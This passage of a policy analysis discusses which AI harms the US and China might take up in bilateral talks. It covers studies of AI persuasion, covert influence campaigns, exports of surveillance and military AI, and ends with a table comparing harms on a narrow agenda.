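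Political manipulation is much more divisive, although the evidence that AI can change people's minds is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first published in June) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

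The models won mainly by supplying more information. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

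Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The participants had agreed to take part in paid surveys, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a stranger who receives an unwanted political message may not reply at all. The findings are therefore more reason to worry about a campaign that can keep people talking shortly before an election than about one that posts slogans online.

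An AI campaign to persuade voters might not need personal data on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes AI more persuasive. A capable model, a supply of facts and access to a messaging service might be enough, so the ability to run such a campaign could spread with open-weight models.

Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on what counts as harmful political content. Kimmel expects that they will never agree on censorship. Beijing could use a joint rule against "harmful political content" to ask for help in suppressing criticism of the Communist Party. Both governments have also run covert influence campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University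 published documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy used AI to create targeted propaganda, which the company denied. The two governments might be able to agree on a narrower rule against AI-generated recordings that impersonate officials, since a fake order from either president could endanger both countries.

### Surveillance and military AI sold to other governments

China is the larger supplier of AI surveillance systems, but American companies sell them too. A 2019 survey by the Carnegie Endowment found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision sell camera networks that can recognise faces or track vehicles, while American companies mostly provide software, data analysis and computing. The figures are old, and because they count countries, a single city project counts as much as a national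 system. China's export market may have grown since then, although joining its new AI organisation, WAICO, does not oblige a country to buy surveillance equipment.

A buyer can use the same surveillance system to find a kidnapped child or to follow a journalist. The seller may lose control once the equipment is running, especially if the buyer stores the data itself. Sellers have more control over cloud services because they can cut off access. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A government could make limits on use a condition of an export licence, but both the US and China would lose business, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American definition of political repression.

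Companies in both countries also sell military systems that use AI. The American company Palantir sold NATO a version of Maven, a system that helps commanders analyse intelligence and select targets. Anduril, another American company, has supplied Taiwan with attack drones that can fly partly by themselves. Chinese companies have sold armed drones to countries including Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. In 2019, Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were advertising some drones as capable of carrying out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Such advertising suggests that the manufacturers expect customers to want this capability, though it does not prove that the drones work as promised.

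The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions does not bind foreign armies that buy American or Chinese drones. Such an army could let a drone choose its targets without either president breaking his word. A seller could use the contract to require human approval for each strike and build that step into the software, but the buyer might later disable it or approve hundreds of targets without examining them. Kitsch Liao told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Developing such scenarios together could at least help the two governments decide which functions they should never sell.

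The United States and China have shown little interest in a wider commitment. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but neither the United States nor China did. Talks on exports would also quickly turn to Taiwan. Beijing would want Washington to stop supplying the island with drones, and Washington would refuse to discuss that as a question of AI safety.

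### What a narrow agenda gains and costs

The table compares these harms with cyberattacks by non-state actors, which the two governments have discussed most openly.

| Harm | Shared interest | Mention in public statements | Tool available | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by non-state actors | Strong | Yes, by Bessent | Incident channel and police requests | Models and tools already in circulation |
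| Biological misuse | Strong | Almost none | Comparison of safety tests and DNA screening | No limit on releasing a dangerous model |
| Spying and sabotage by the two states | Weak | Mostly accusations | Voluntary UN rules | No way to verify restraint |
| Fraud | Strong | None in the summit's AI clauses | Joint police work and sanctions | Individual cases too small for the channel |
| Sexual imagery | Fairly strong | None in the summit's AI clauses | Removal laws and checks on training data | Models that people run at home |
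| Political manipulation | Weak | None beyond general references to misuse | Labels and rules against impersonation | No common definition |
| Surveillance exports | Weak | None in the summit's AI clauses | Export licences and control of cloud services | No agreed limits on what buyers do |
| Military AI exports | Limited | Only human control of military decisions | Conditions in contracts and software | No promise from buyers |

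There is a good argument for leaving most of these subjects out. The former negotiators whom Kimmel consulted gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Campbell also considers narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks more likely than a sweeping agreement (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Time, 2026).

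Trump's way of negotiating might also favour small bargains. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that his transactional approach could create unexpected openings for cooperation on shared risks. For example, he could accept an exchange on hospital security without first settling a dispute about censorship. If the agenda also included arms for Taiwan and surveillance in Xinjiang, either side could use those disputes as a reason to end the talks.

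But the argument for a narrow agenda does not justify leaving out biology. Both groups in Kimmel's survey saw value in discussing it, and doing so would not require either government to give up its own operations. The survey measured expert opinion, so it cannot show that Beijing would agree. Still, a small technical group on biological safeguards would fit the narrow approach better than many of the trade disputes the same officials already discuss.

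Leaving the other harms out of the talks would hurt some victims more than others. Police, courts and financial regulators can pursue fraud and abusive images outside the dialogue, so victims lose relatively little if those agencies do their work. People whose governments buy surveillance systems have fewer alternatives. A journalist in a third country can't vote in the United States or influence the Chinese Communist Party, and the journalist's own government may be buying the system. If Washington and Beijing keep exports off the agenda to protect the talks, the journalist will have to rely on sellers to restrain themselves or on export laws that neither government has much reason to tighten.
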